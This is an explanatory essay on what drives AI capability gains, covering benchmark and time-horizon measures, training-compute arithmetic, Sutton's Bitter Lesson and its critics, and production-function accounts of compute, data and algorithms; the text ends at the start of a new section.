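# Why AI Capabilities Keep Improving: The Bitter Lesson and the AI Production Function

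## The question and the basic terms

Large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that write text and software and answer questions. Developers train these programs instead of writing rules for their behaviour. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers in the program until it predicts an enormous body of text well. The results have improved year after year. The best model of 2019 could write a few plausible paragraphs, while the best models of late 2026 can complete some research tasks that would take a skilled engineer hours.

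Over the same years, developers bought more computing power, collected more and better data, and found better training methods. Because these all grew together, it is hard to tell which produced the rise. It is harder still to tell whether the rise would continue if one of them stopped growing, for instance if chips or electricity ran short. Forecasts of AI depend heavily on the answer, as do policies that try to slow or speed AI through a single input, such as export controls on chips.

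### Two measures of the rise

Researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of problems. Once the best models solve nearly all the problems in a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them, and its scores level off whether or not models are still improving. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. It used nearly 40 benchmarks at launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's index value to its expected score, so a 2023 model can be compared with a 2026 model even if no single benchmark suits both. The units are arbitrary; Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

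GPT-4 scored 126.2 on that scale in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that the top score has since risen in roughly a straight line at 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason this way. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, now lead the index, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. The blogger Zvi rates the two as level in *AI #195*. Small gaps between scores mean little, since Epoch's 90% confidence interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range that includes several of its rivals.

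METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs to do it, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. GPT-5's time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure describes how hard the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person does.

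The horizon has grown exponentially. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026), using a larger set of tasks, estimated a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series. Recent growth is faster, with a doubling about every four months. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

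METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continues for some capabilities, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one test, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

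The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold gains in horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

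A larger doubt is whether METR's chart reflects real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons, and he seems to be right about the level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents (models that act on their own with tools) succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which is far below 16 hours. In Hong's test at Epoch, none of six models, including the two that lead the ECI, met Epoch's standard for an employee on its own work tasks. But OpenAI's estimate was only 23% in March, so performance on messier work has also risen steeply. The safest reading is that capability has risen quickly on well-specified tasks, and from a lower base on the rest.

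AI progress may have sped up. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has grown about 90% faster since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, which Zvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also reports. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check this explanation.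 Compute can still account for much of the steady progress even if it did not cause the acceleration.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters is the model's size. Before training, software splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

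Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss measures the error. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, 2.30 if it gave one tenth, and zero if it was certain. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each parameter would lower the loss, moves all the parameters slightly in those directions, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

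Repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens is pretraining. The network learns grammar and geography because they help it predict; nobody enters them as rules. Loss is convenient for researchers because it falls smoothly and they can measure it precisely. But a given fall in loss does not translate in any simple way into capabilities such as fixing a program or proving a theorem. Many of the cleanest experiments on AI progress measure loss, even though most people care about capability.

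After pretraining, a model can continue documents, which is only loosely related to being useful. In post-training, developers change how it acts by training it on examples of good responses and by using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning has worked especially well in coding and mathematics, where a program can do the checking. It is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to observe, as in choosing a research direction, and that probably explains some of the weakness in judgment that METR found.

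Inference is the use of a trained model. The model produces one token at a time and repeats its calculations for each one, while its parameters stay fixed. A longer chain of reasoning therefore takes more computation, and on hard problems it often gives a better answer. Developers can thus improve results by using more computation during training, inference, or both.

### Counting the computation

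Compute, in this field, means the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For an ordinary language model a simple rule gives the training total:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the network uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, which adds 4 FLOP.

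Under the rule, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens takes 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion, or about 1.2e22 FLOP (12 followed by 21 zeros). This would take most of a year on one chip that sustains 4e14 operations a second, or a little over eight hours on a thousand of them working together without loss of efficiency.

Running the model requires only the forward calculation, which takes about 2 × N FLOP per token, or 20 billion FLOP for the model in the example. Inference would have used as much compute as training once the model had processed 600 billion tokens for its users, three times the amount of its training data.

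The rule is an approximation that omits some of the computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text. Many current models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, and for those models N should count only the parameters in use. The rule also covers only a single training run, while developers use additional compute for experiments and failed attempts.

Even so, it clears up a common confusion about model size. People often list size next to compute and data as though it were a further resource. But a developer with 1.2e22 FLOP to spend can divide them in many ways:

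| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 400 billion | 1.2e22 FLOP | 10 billion FLOP |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2e22 FLOP | 20 billion FLOP |
| 20 billion | 100 billion | 1.2e22 FLOP | 40 billion FLOP |
| 40 billion | 50 billion | 1.2e22 FLOP | 80 billion FLOP |

With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who doubles the parameters has to halve the tokens. Making a model larger is one way to use compute, so crediting some of the progress to compute and a further share to larger models risks counting the same thing twice. The division between parameters and tokens still matters, because some divisions give a much better model than others and because a larger model takes more compute every time someone uses it. The number of tokens appears in the rule too, but data differs from model size because the text has to exist,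 and its quality affects the result in ways that a count of operations doesn't capture.

### Two frames

The name "Bitter Lesson" comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019). Sutton reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use growing amounts of computation eventually beat, by a wide margin, methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. He gave the falling price of computation as the underlying reason.

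In economics, a production function relates output to inputs, such as a farm's harvest to its land, labour and fertiliser. The AI production function relates a model's capability to compute, data and algorithms, and often to model size as well. Economists and AI researchers use it to study how much each input has contributed to the rise in capability. A related function, the research production function, relates improvements in algorithms to researchers' work and the compute used for experiments.

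The bitter lesson and the production function answer different questions, although people sometimes treat them as rivals, one crediting compute and the other ideas. Sutton made a claim about which methods win, whereas the production function is a way of dividing credit that favours no method in advance. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models now use, fits both accounts. In a production-function account, it is an algorithmic improvement because it gets more out of the same compute. It also supports Sutton's argument because it contains little built-in knowledge of language and improves greatly with scale. Even if better algorithms had supplied half of all progress, Sutton could still be right, provided that those algorithms were general.

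Knowing how much each input contributed to past progress also isn't enough to predict what would happen if one stopped growing. Two inputs may each have contributed a great deal only because the other was growing too.

### Kinds of evidence

The oldest evidence comes from case histories of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. They show which approach won in practice after years of serious competition. But hardware, data and methods all changed during those years, so it is hard to tell from the histories how much each contributed. Head-to-head tests are more controlled. Researchers give the same task to a system with built-in knowledge and to one that has to learn everything, then compare the two. These tests bear directly on Sutton's claim, though usually with systems small enough for a research group to afford.

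The most exact evidence about the production function comes from training many models specifically to compare them. In a scaling experiment, researchers keep the training recipe fixed and vary size, data and compute. This shows how each affects loss, but not how much a better recipe would help. In an ablation, researchers instead remove one component of the recipe, or swap in an older one, and measure how much more compute it takes to reach the same performance. Ablations isolate causes about as well as any method in the field, but scale is again the weakness, since a component that saves little compute in a small model may save a great deal in a large one.

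Statistical studies of released models cover the systems people want to explain, including the largest. But nobody assigned the inputs at random. Newer models tend to have more compute, better data and better algorithms all at once, which makes their effects hard to separate, and companies often keep the amounts secret. Deployed systems provide evidence about developments since the classic experiments, especially reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but much of that evidence comes from the developers themselves. Figures on the growth of chips, data and research staff do not measure how much any input contributed to progress. They are still needed to judge whether progress can continue, because an input that has mattered a great deal may be about to run short.

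## What the Bitter Lesson claims

Sutton's essay, a short blog post published on 13 March 2019, identifies a pattern in the history of AI, explains it, describes the methods that win, and advises researchers. Readers often remember only its headline claim, that computation wins. Each of the four parts needs its own kind of evidence, and a reader can accept some while rejecting others.

### The argument of the essay

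Sutton describes a historical pattern in AI research, with examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. This always helps in the short term and is satisfying to the researcher, but in the long run it stops helping and can even hold back progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

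In his second observation, Sutton agrees that built-in knowledge always helps at first, so showing that expert knowledge improved a system this year does not refute him.

He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost per unit of computation. Researchers usually plan a project around a fixed amount of computing power, which makes using human knowledge one of the few ways to get better results. But over a period only slightly longer than the project, far more computation becomes available, and the knowledge that compensated for limited computation loses its value.

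Cheaper computation benefits both approaches, so it cannot by itself explain why general methods overtake those built on human knowledge. A chess program full of expert rules also runs faster on a faster machine. To overtake it, a general method has to gain more from each increase in computation. Sutton expected this because built-in knowledge tends to complicate a system in ways that make it harder to scale, time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and researchers become psychologically committed to their choice. He admitted that the two "need not run counter to each other". This part of the argument therefore depends on researchers' habits as well as on technology, and a team that combined the two approaches well could be an exception.

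The winning methods are search and learning. Search means trying many possible courses of action and comparing the results, as a chess program does when it looks ahead through possible moves. Learning means adjusting a system in response to data or to its own attempts. With more computation, a search can look further ahead and a learner can practise more. In self-play, for example, a program improves by playing against itself, so more computation gives it more games to learn from. Sutton wrote that these two methods "seem to scale arbitrarily".

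Sutton bases this advice on his view that the contents of minds are endlessly complex because the world they deal with is. He tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things. "We want AI agents that can discover like we can," he wrote. The advice goes further than the history does, since someone could accept all four observations and still think that a few simple facts about space are worth building in.

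Algorithms still matter in this argument. Search and learning are algorithms, and Sutton wrote that general methods won once computation was plentiful and "a means was found to put it to good use". The argument also doesn't imply that a larger model is always better. Sutton never discussed model size, and he didn't recommend large networks that waste their computation. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Rogers (2026) distinguishes a "soft" reading, in which methods that use computation have historically beaten methods that use human knowledge, from a "hard" reading, in which scale is all you need. Sutton's essay supports only the soft reading, and Rogers doubts that many researchers who work on language seriously hold the hard one.

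### What counts as built-in knowledge

Every learning system has some structure that its designers chose, so the Bitter Lesson's claim depends heavily on which structure counts as built-in human knowledge. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, are a good test case. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that can detect an ear in one corner can detect one anywhere. Their designers have thus built in the fact that an object stays the same object when it moves.

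Sutton counted these networks as a success for his side because they use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Yet he also listed symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, and convolution relies on a symmetry. The two passages are consistent only if the lesson is a matter of degree, meaning that systems with less built-in knowledge eventually beat systems with more.

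Six days after the essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks attacked it on this point in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He wrote that making a network learn that objects can appear anywhere in the frame would increase the resources needed for learning by many orders of magnitude. He also argued more broadly that machine learning moves human work around without removing it, because people still design a network and a training regime for each problem, and engineers who build specialised chips still have to work out which shortcuts preserve the results.

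Brooks's most interesting example is a network trained for autonomous driving that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, he argued, because they know that stop signs are red and perceive the red correctly under different kinds of light. Engineers could try to correct the network by collecting and labelling many more images, but he thought this would build in knowledge just as surely as adding a component for handling colour.

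Sutton could answer that some human work carries over much better than the rest. A good training procedure can be used in many fields, while a rule about rooks is useful only in chess. Developments since 2019 have mostly supported this answer. In 2019 Brooks could write that most machine learning problems needed a specific network. Silver and Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a single language model can now write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. Designing such a model still took ingenuity, but the same design now works for a huge range of tasks. Brooks's point about labels has held up better, because language models learn from an enormous amount of material that people wrote.

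Another objection is that building in human knowledge can help when that knowledge is exactly true. In his notes on the essay, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of simulating particle physics on a grid, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the known symmetries. Danilo Rezende of Google DeepMind replied to Cranmer that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically.

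A commenter under Brooks's post suggested that built-in knowledge should rule out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones. The symmetries of a physical law meet this criterion, but a maxim about good chess positions usually doesn't, because it has exceptions that a strong player needs to find. Sutton makes a strong case against building in knowledge like the chess maxim, but his advice against building in symmetries seems too sweeping.

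### How long the long run is

Nielsen mainly objects to the word "ultimately". General methods may ultimately win, but that could take 5, 20 or 100 years, so the claim doesn't help anyone decide what to build this decade. Sutton's own timescales vary widely. He wrote that much more computation becomes available in slightly longer than a typical research project takes, but also that computer Go followed computer chess by 20 years.

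A simple calculation shows why the wait can vary so much. Suppose that expert knowledge helps a system as much as k times more computation would, and that the price of computation halves every T years. At a constant budget, a general method will match the expert system's original performance after this many years:

t = T × log₂(k)

If the price of computation halves every two years, expert knowledge worth a tenfold increase in computation keeps its advantage for a little under seven years, and knowledge worth a thousandfold increase keeps it for about 20. These numbers are invented, and they hold only if the expert system doesn't improve. But they show how a company could fully accept the bitter lesson and still be right to build expert knowledge into its next product.

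Deep Blue, the machine that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, seems to have been in that position. It searched on a massive scale, but it also judged positions by thousands of features, many of which came from chess experts. Nielsen calls it a hybrid. AlphaZero, a much later DeepMind program, learned chess by self-play from the rules alone. Nielsen guesses that its approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue on 1997 hardware, though he admits he has no evidence for this. Even if Nielsen is right, the example doesn't refute the lesson, because Sutton's second observation allows for it, but it is a reason to be wary of planning by the lesson.

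The price of computation might also stop falling so quickly. Brooks reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. If prices followed the same path, the tenfold advantage in the example would last 66 years. He also worried about power, since a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts and a human brain needs 20. Nielsen also expected a gradual slowdown, but guessed that specialised and three-dimensional chips could still improve computation per dollar by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades.

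Developers can also get more computation by spending more money. Nielsen notes that this isn't strictly relevant to an argument about the cost per unit, though in practice it works in the same direction. Budgets can grow much faster than prices fall, but not for as long, because the money eventually runs out. Growth in compute from larger budgets therefore supports Sutton's long-run prediction less than growth from cheaper chips does.

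Brooks thought that the rising cost of training made this an unsustainable way to advance the field, but capability has kept rising in the more than seven years since he wrote. His own "better lesson" was that researchers should count everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity and energy. That is sensible advice about which methods are worth the resources they use, but Sutton was asking which methods end up performing best.

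Sutton's claim is hard to test because whenever a system with expert knowledge is ahead, his supporters can reply that the long run hasn't arrived yet. It becomes testable only with a deadline. One could choose a field where expert knowledge leads today, and wait until computation is a thousand times cheaper and serious teams have tried general methods. If the systems with expert knowledge still led by as much as before, that would count against him.

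The choice of examples raises a similar problem. Nielsen points out that nobody uses deep learning to build pocket calculators or operating systems. In integer factorisation, which means splitting a number into its prime factors, algorithms that came from human understanding have brought far more progress than Moore's Law. Defining AI as the problems that human understanding handles badly would exclude these cases, but it would also make the lesson close to true by definition. Sutton might say instead that a calculator's task can be specified exactly, so nothing has to be learned, whereas nobody can write down exactly what makes a face recognisable. That distinction seems fair, but it limits the lesson in a way he did not spell out.

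Nielsen concludes that the lesson is a heuristic to keep in mind, and that one has to proceed empirically. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

### Whether language models are an example

In the same interview, Sutton said that language models use massive computation and keep improving with more of it, up to the limits of the internet's text. But he said they are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge. Adding more human text improves them, which feels good, just as building in knowledge always has. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and lost out.

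He had other reasons besides the supply of text. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say rather than what will happen, has no goal in the world by which to judge an answer right or wrong, and doesn't go on learning while people use it. Patel objected that developers now train models by reinforcement learning to solve difficult mathematics problems, which gives them the goal of getting the answer right, and that these models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Sutton replied that mathematics is more like planning with known rules, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned. He thus accepted that such models can have a goal in mathematics, but left open how far this training method extends.

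Part of the disagreement is about what "human knowledge" means. Sutton's essay concerns researchers who put their own knowledge of a problem into a system, and the people who wrote the text on the internet were not designing an AI. If the term covers only the designers' knowledge, language models are an excellent example of the bitter lesson, because nobody programs the rules of grammar into them. But they look much more like the expert systems Sutton criticised if it also covers the knowledge in their training data.

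Rogers calls this gap the "human knowledge loophole". In chess or Go, a program can generate as many games as it needs, but someone has to write text before a model can learn from it. She argues that scaling has made developers more dependent on handmade knowledge. Some select training data to raise scores on chosen benchmarks, which she likens to the older practice of writing out patterns by hand. She doesn't think model-generated text removes this dependence because, as she explains in her slides, it can teach the form of a summary but cannot supply the facts. Her argument is most convincing for knowledge about people and their changing world. It is weaker for mathematics and programming, where an automatic checker can confirm that a model's solution works even if no person ever wrote it down.

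Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, argue that AI should get most of its data in this second way. They think developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Imitation also can't produce a theorem that nobody has discovered. Data from an agent's own experience keeps getting better as the agent improves.

Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to rewards. If a human expert judges a plan before anyone has tried it, training can't reward a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They therefore want grounded rewards, which come from the results of an action. For example, an AI tutor might learn from its students' exam results, and a system that designs materials might learn from measurements of their strength.

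Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that software can check. It was the first program to earn a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). AlphaProof started with around a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. That thousand-to-one ratio of experience to human data fits Sutton's view, but the example doesn't show that the program could have succeeded without the human proofs it started with. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that earlier systems trained purely by reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems, such as games, to open-ended ones; human data provided the breadth those systems lacked.

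In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel first sets out Sutton's position sympathetically, including the complaint that models learn nothing during deployment, when they use most of their computation. He then argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other, because imitation provides the starting point that reinforcement learning needs. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes succeeds. A network that starts from random numbers would almost never produce a working application, so a checker would have nothing to reward. A model that has learned from human text occasionally succeeds, and training can build on those successes.

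Patel borrows a comparison from OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who likened human text to fossil fuel. The supply of fossil fuel is limited, but an economy could not have gone from water wheels to solar panels without it. Patel also cites DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo first learned from human games and became better than any human player. AlphaZero, which used no human games, was better still. Patel thinks human data was no longer necessary by then, but that starting with it had done no harm.

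Sutton had already answered this in his interview with Patel. He said people could in principle start with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but in practice this has always turned out badly because they get locked into the first approach. He described his psychological explanation for this as speculation. AlphaGo looks like an exception, since DeepMind moved on from human games without getting stuck. But the rules of Go let a program practise in an exact simulation that takes little compute. A language model has nothing comparable for most of what it does, so giving up human data would be far harder.

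Patel agrees with Sutton that a general method that needs no initial knowledge will probably emerge eventually and outperform everything before it. He expects that if language models reach human-level intelligence first, the successors they build will follow Sutton's vision. Patel and Sutton disagree about whether language models lead towards such a system or away from it. Sutton's case would be much stronger if an agent that had never trained on human text could match language models across a wide range of tasks.

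*Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (The Tech, 2026) describes OaK, short for "options and knowledge", the design Sutton presented at MIT. An OaK agent would set its own sub-problems, learn ways to solve them, and use what it learned to predict the results of its actions. Sutton said he couldn't show large-scale examples because the design needs reliable continual learning, and neural networks still tend to forget old skills when they learn new ones. He said the field has needed a solution for 40 years. He was also less categorical about built-in knowledge than in 2019, predicting that future textbooks will recommend some of it but emphasize systems that grow their own. On whether another approach will supersede language models, he said, "We just have to see."

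### The "Big Blob of Compute"

Many people who build language models take the bitter lesson as support for what they do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Patel, in *Dario Amodei*, an interview of February 2026, that he had reached basically the same hypothesis before Sutton published. He set it out in an internal document, which he dates to 2017, called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It holds that clever new techniques don't matter very much, and that only a few things do. Amodei recalled seven:

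- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality of the data, which should cover a broad range of material
- how long training lasts
- an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal in reinforcement learning
- normalisation and conditioning, which he counted as two items and which keep the calculations numerically stable

These seven inputs overlap, since a longer training run is one way to use more compute. A larger model is another, which may be why model size isn't on the list.

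The hypothesis also differs from Sutton's essay in two important ways. Amodei lists the quality and breadth of data as a separate factor, while Sutton now regards dependence on human data as the weakness of language models. Amodei's dismissal of cleverness also goes further than anything Sutton wrote. That dismissal is hard to take literally, because two items on Amodei's list, finding a good objective and keeping a huge calculation stable, require clever methods. A more defensible version is that a few algorithmic problems matter a great deal and most of the others matter little. Researchers can measure how much the others matter.

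Amodei told Patel that reinforcement learning now scales the way pretraining does. On mathematics contests, a model's score rises log-linearly with training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds roughly the same number of points. Other companies have published similar results. Amodei said that Anthropic sees the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks, but the only evidence for that wider claim is his statement, and his company sells the models.

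Patel raised a version of Sutton's objection with Amodei, arguing that a system able to learn as people do would not need specially built training environments to master Excel or a web browser. Patel had already argued in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) that building in such skills is pointless if models will soon learn on the job. Amodei answered that the aim is to train on a broad range of tasks, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of literary text and generalised poorly. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a broad collection of web pages and could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although it had never seen that exact problem. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as the range of training tasks widens.

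He conceded that efficiency is a real puzzle, since models train on trillions of words, far more than any person ever sees. He suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human learning and human evolution, because a brain starts life with a lot of structure while a network starts with random numbers. This partly supports Brooks, because it accepts that built-in structure is what lets people learn from so few examples. But evolution produced that structure through a very long process of trial and error, without a designer, so Sutton could fairly call it a kind of search.

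Amodei's main remaining doubt is about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He told Patel that training on checkable tasks already improves performance on other tasks, and that he is almost certain this will be enough. The grounded rewards that Silver and Sutton propose would let a system learn from real outcomes, but a Mars mission would take years to produce a single one.

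## How the AI production function divides credit among inputs

A bakery's production function relates its daily loaves to inputs such as ovens and baking methods. Suppose the bakery has two ovens that each bake 100 loaves a day. The owner buys two more ovens and learns a method that halves the baking time, so output rises from 200 loaves a day to 800. We might ask how many of the 600 extra loaves came from the ovens and how many from the method.

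The credit each change gets depends on which comes first in the calculation. Adding the ovens takes output from 200 loaves to 400, and the method then takes it from 400 to 800, so the ovens account for 200 loaves and the method for 400. Putting the method first swaps these numbers. Economists usually count in ratios instead. Each change doubled output, so each gets half the credit in either order. But this works only because the new method doubles output however many ovens the bakery has. If the method suited large bakeries better than small ones, the order would matter again.

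The AI production function has the same difficulty. People who disagree about what drives AI progress sometimes disagree about the evidence, but often they have just chosen different inputs or different ways of counting.

### The list of inputs

OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", named three factors behind AI progress: algorithmic innovation, data, and the compute available for training. Data included both labelled examples and interactive environments, such as games in which a program can practise. The analysis dealt almost entirely with compute because it is easy to count, while the other two are hard to track. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) used the same three factors and studied compute for the same reason. Compute is therefore prominent in this literature partly because it is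 easy to measure, and its prominence is not evidence that it contributed the most.

Ben Buchanan named the three inputs the "AI triad" in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (2020), a paper for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In his summary, machine learning systems "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". Buchanan applied the triad to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its engineers filtered almost a trillion words down to about 540 gigabytes of text, devised an algorithm with 175 billion parameters, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. He thus counted model size as part of the algorithm, although a larger model is also a way to use more compute.

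Buchanan's triad describes only machine learning, which he contrasted with expert systems, using Deep Blue as his example. The triad doesn't list built-in knowledge separately, so anyone who uses it has to count that knowledge under algorithms, together with the general methods that Sutton wanted to contrast with built-in knowledge.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses the same three inputs. It estimates that training compute for the largest models has grown about 5-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency 2- to 6-fold, and training datasets 2.5-fold. These are growth rates and don't show how much each input contributed to capability gains. The report also lists specialised labour among the resources a developer needs and treats energy as a possible bottleneck.

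The economist Maximilian Kasy, in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI* (2026), writes the function as L(N, D), which relates the number of parameters N and the amount of data D to the expected loss. Compute affects the loss through N, because developers choose the largest useful model their compute budget allows. Statistical theory predicts diminishing returns to both inputs. With too little data, a model fits accidents in its training examples as if they were general patterns, and more data reduces that error. More compute allows a larger model, which can capture real patterns that a smaller one misses, but this helps only if data is abundant.

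Researchers have fitted formulas of this kind, called scaling laws, to real training runs. Kasy infers from them that a company could dominate the industry only by buying compute and data on a massive scale, and that clever algorithm design wouldn't have been enough. The formulas support the claim about scale much better than the claim about algorithms, because researchers usually fit them to models trained with the same recipe.

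Kasy also lists expertise and energy among the inputs, because he is mainly interested in who controls AI, and anyone who controls a necessary input has some power over the result. For dividing credit, however, counting both energy and compute counts the same contribution twice, because chips turn electricity into arithmetic operations. Some people add engineering quality as a fourth input, but it also overlaps with the others. Engineers who keep thousands of chips busy give the developer more compute, and those who stop a training run from becoming unstable have arguably improved the algorithm.

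### Making models and finding algorithms

Researchers' talent is hard to place on the list of inputs because it does not go directly into a training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) handles this with two functions. In the first, training compute and algorithmic efficiency produce a model's capability. In the second, called the research production function, researchers and existing AI systems improve algorithmic efficiency.

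Compute enters both functions, since researchers run experiments to learn which ideas work. These experiments can be small. By the estimates in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, the research that introduced the transformer used about 8e18 FLOP, roughly 900 times less than a large translation system of the same period. Crediting the transformer to algorithms alone leaves out that compute and the compute used on ideas that failed.

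Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, put computers and researchers into a single function:

Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Y is the output of AI research, measured by papers, patents and benchmark results. K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of people working in relevant occupations, and A covers everything else. Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Here, 1% more computing power raises output by 0.2%.

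An input's contribution to growth is its elasticity multiplied by its growth rate. Computing power has a small elasticity but can still contribute a lot because it grows quickly. It doubled about every two years, which alone would double output every ten years, about as fast as papers and patents grew. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that cheaper computation was the dominant driver of progress, though researchers mattered too.

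The exponents are the function's weak point, because Douglas and Verstyuk derived them by assuming that organisations pay each input according to what it contributes. US research organisations spend about 80% of their value added on employees, so they gave labour an exponent of 0.8 and computing power the remaining 0.2. This is standard practice in economics, but nobody observed what happens to AI research when computing power changes and staff numbers don't. The function also fits AI benchmarks badly, because benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than it implies. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest the reason is that AI took a growing share of the world's computing power, whereas they had assumed a constant share.

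### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

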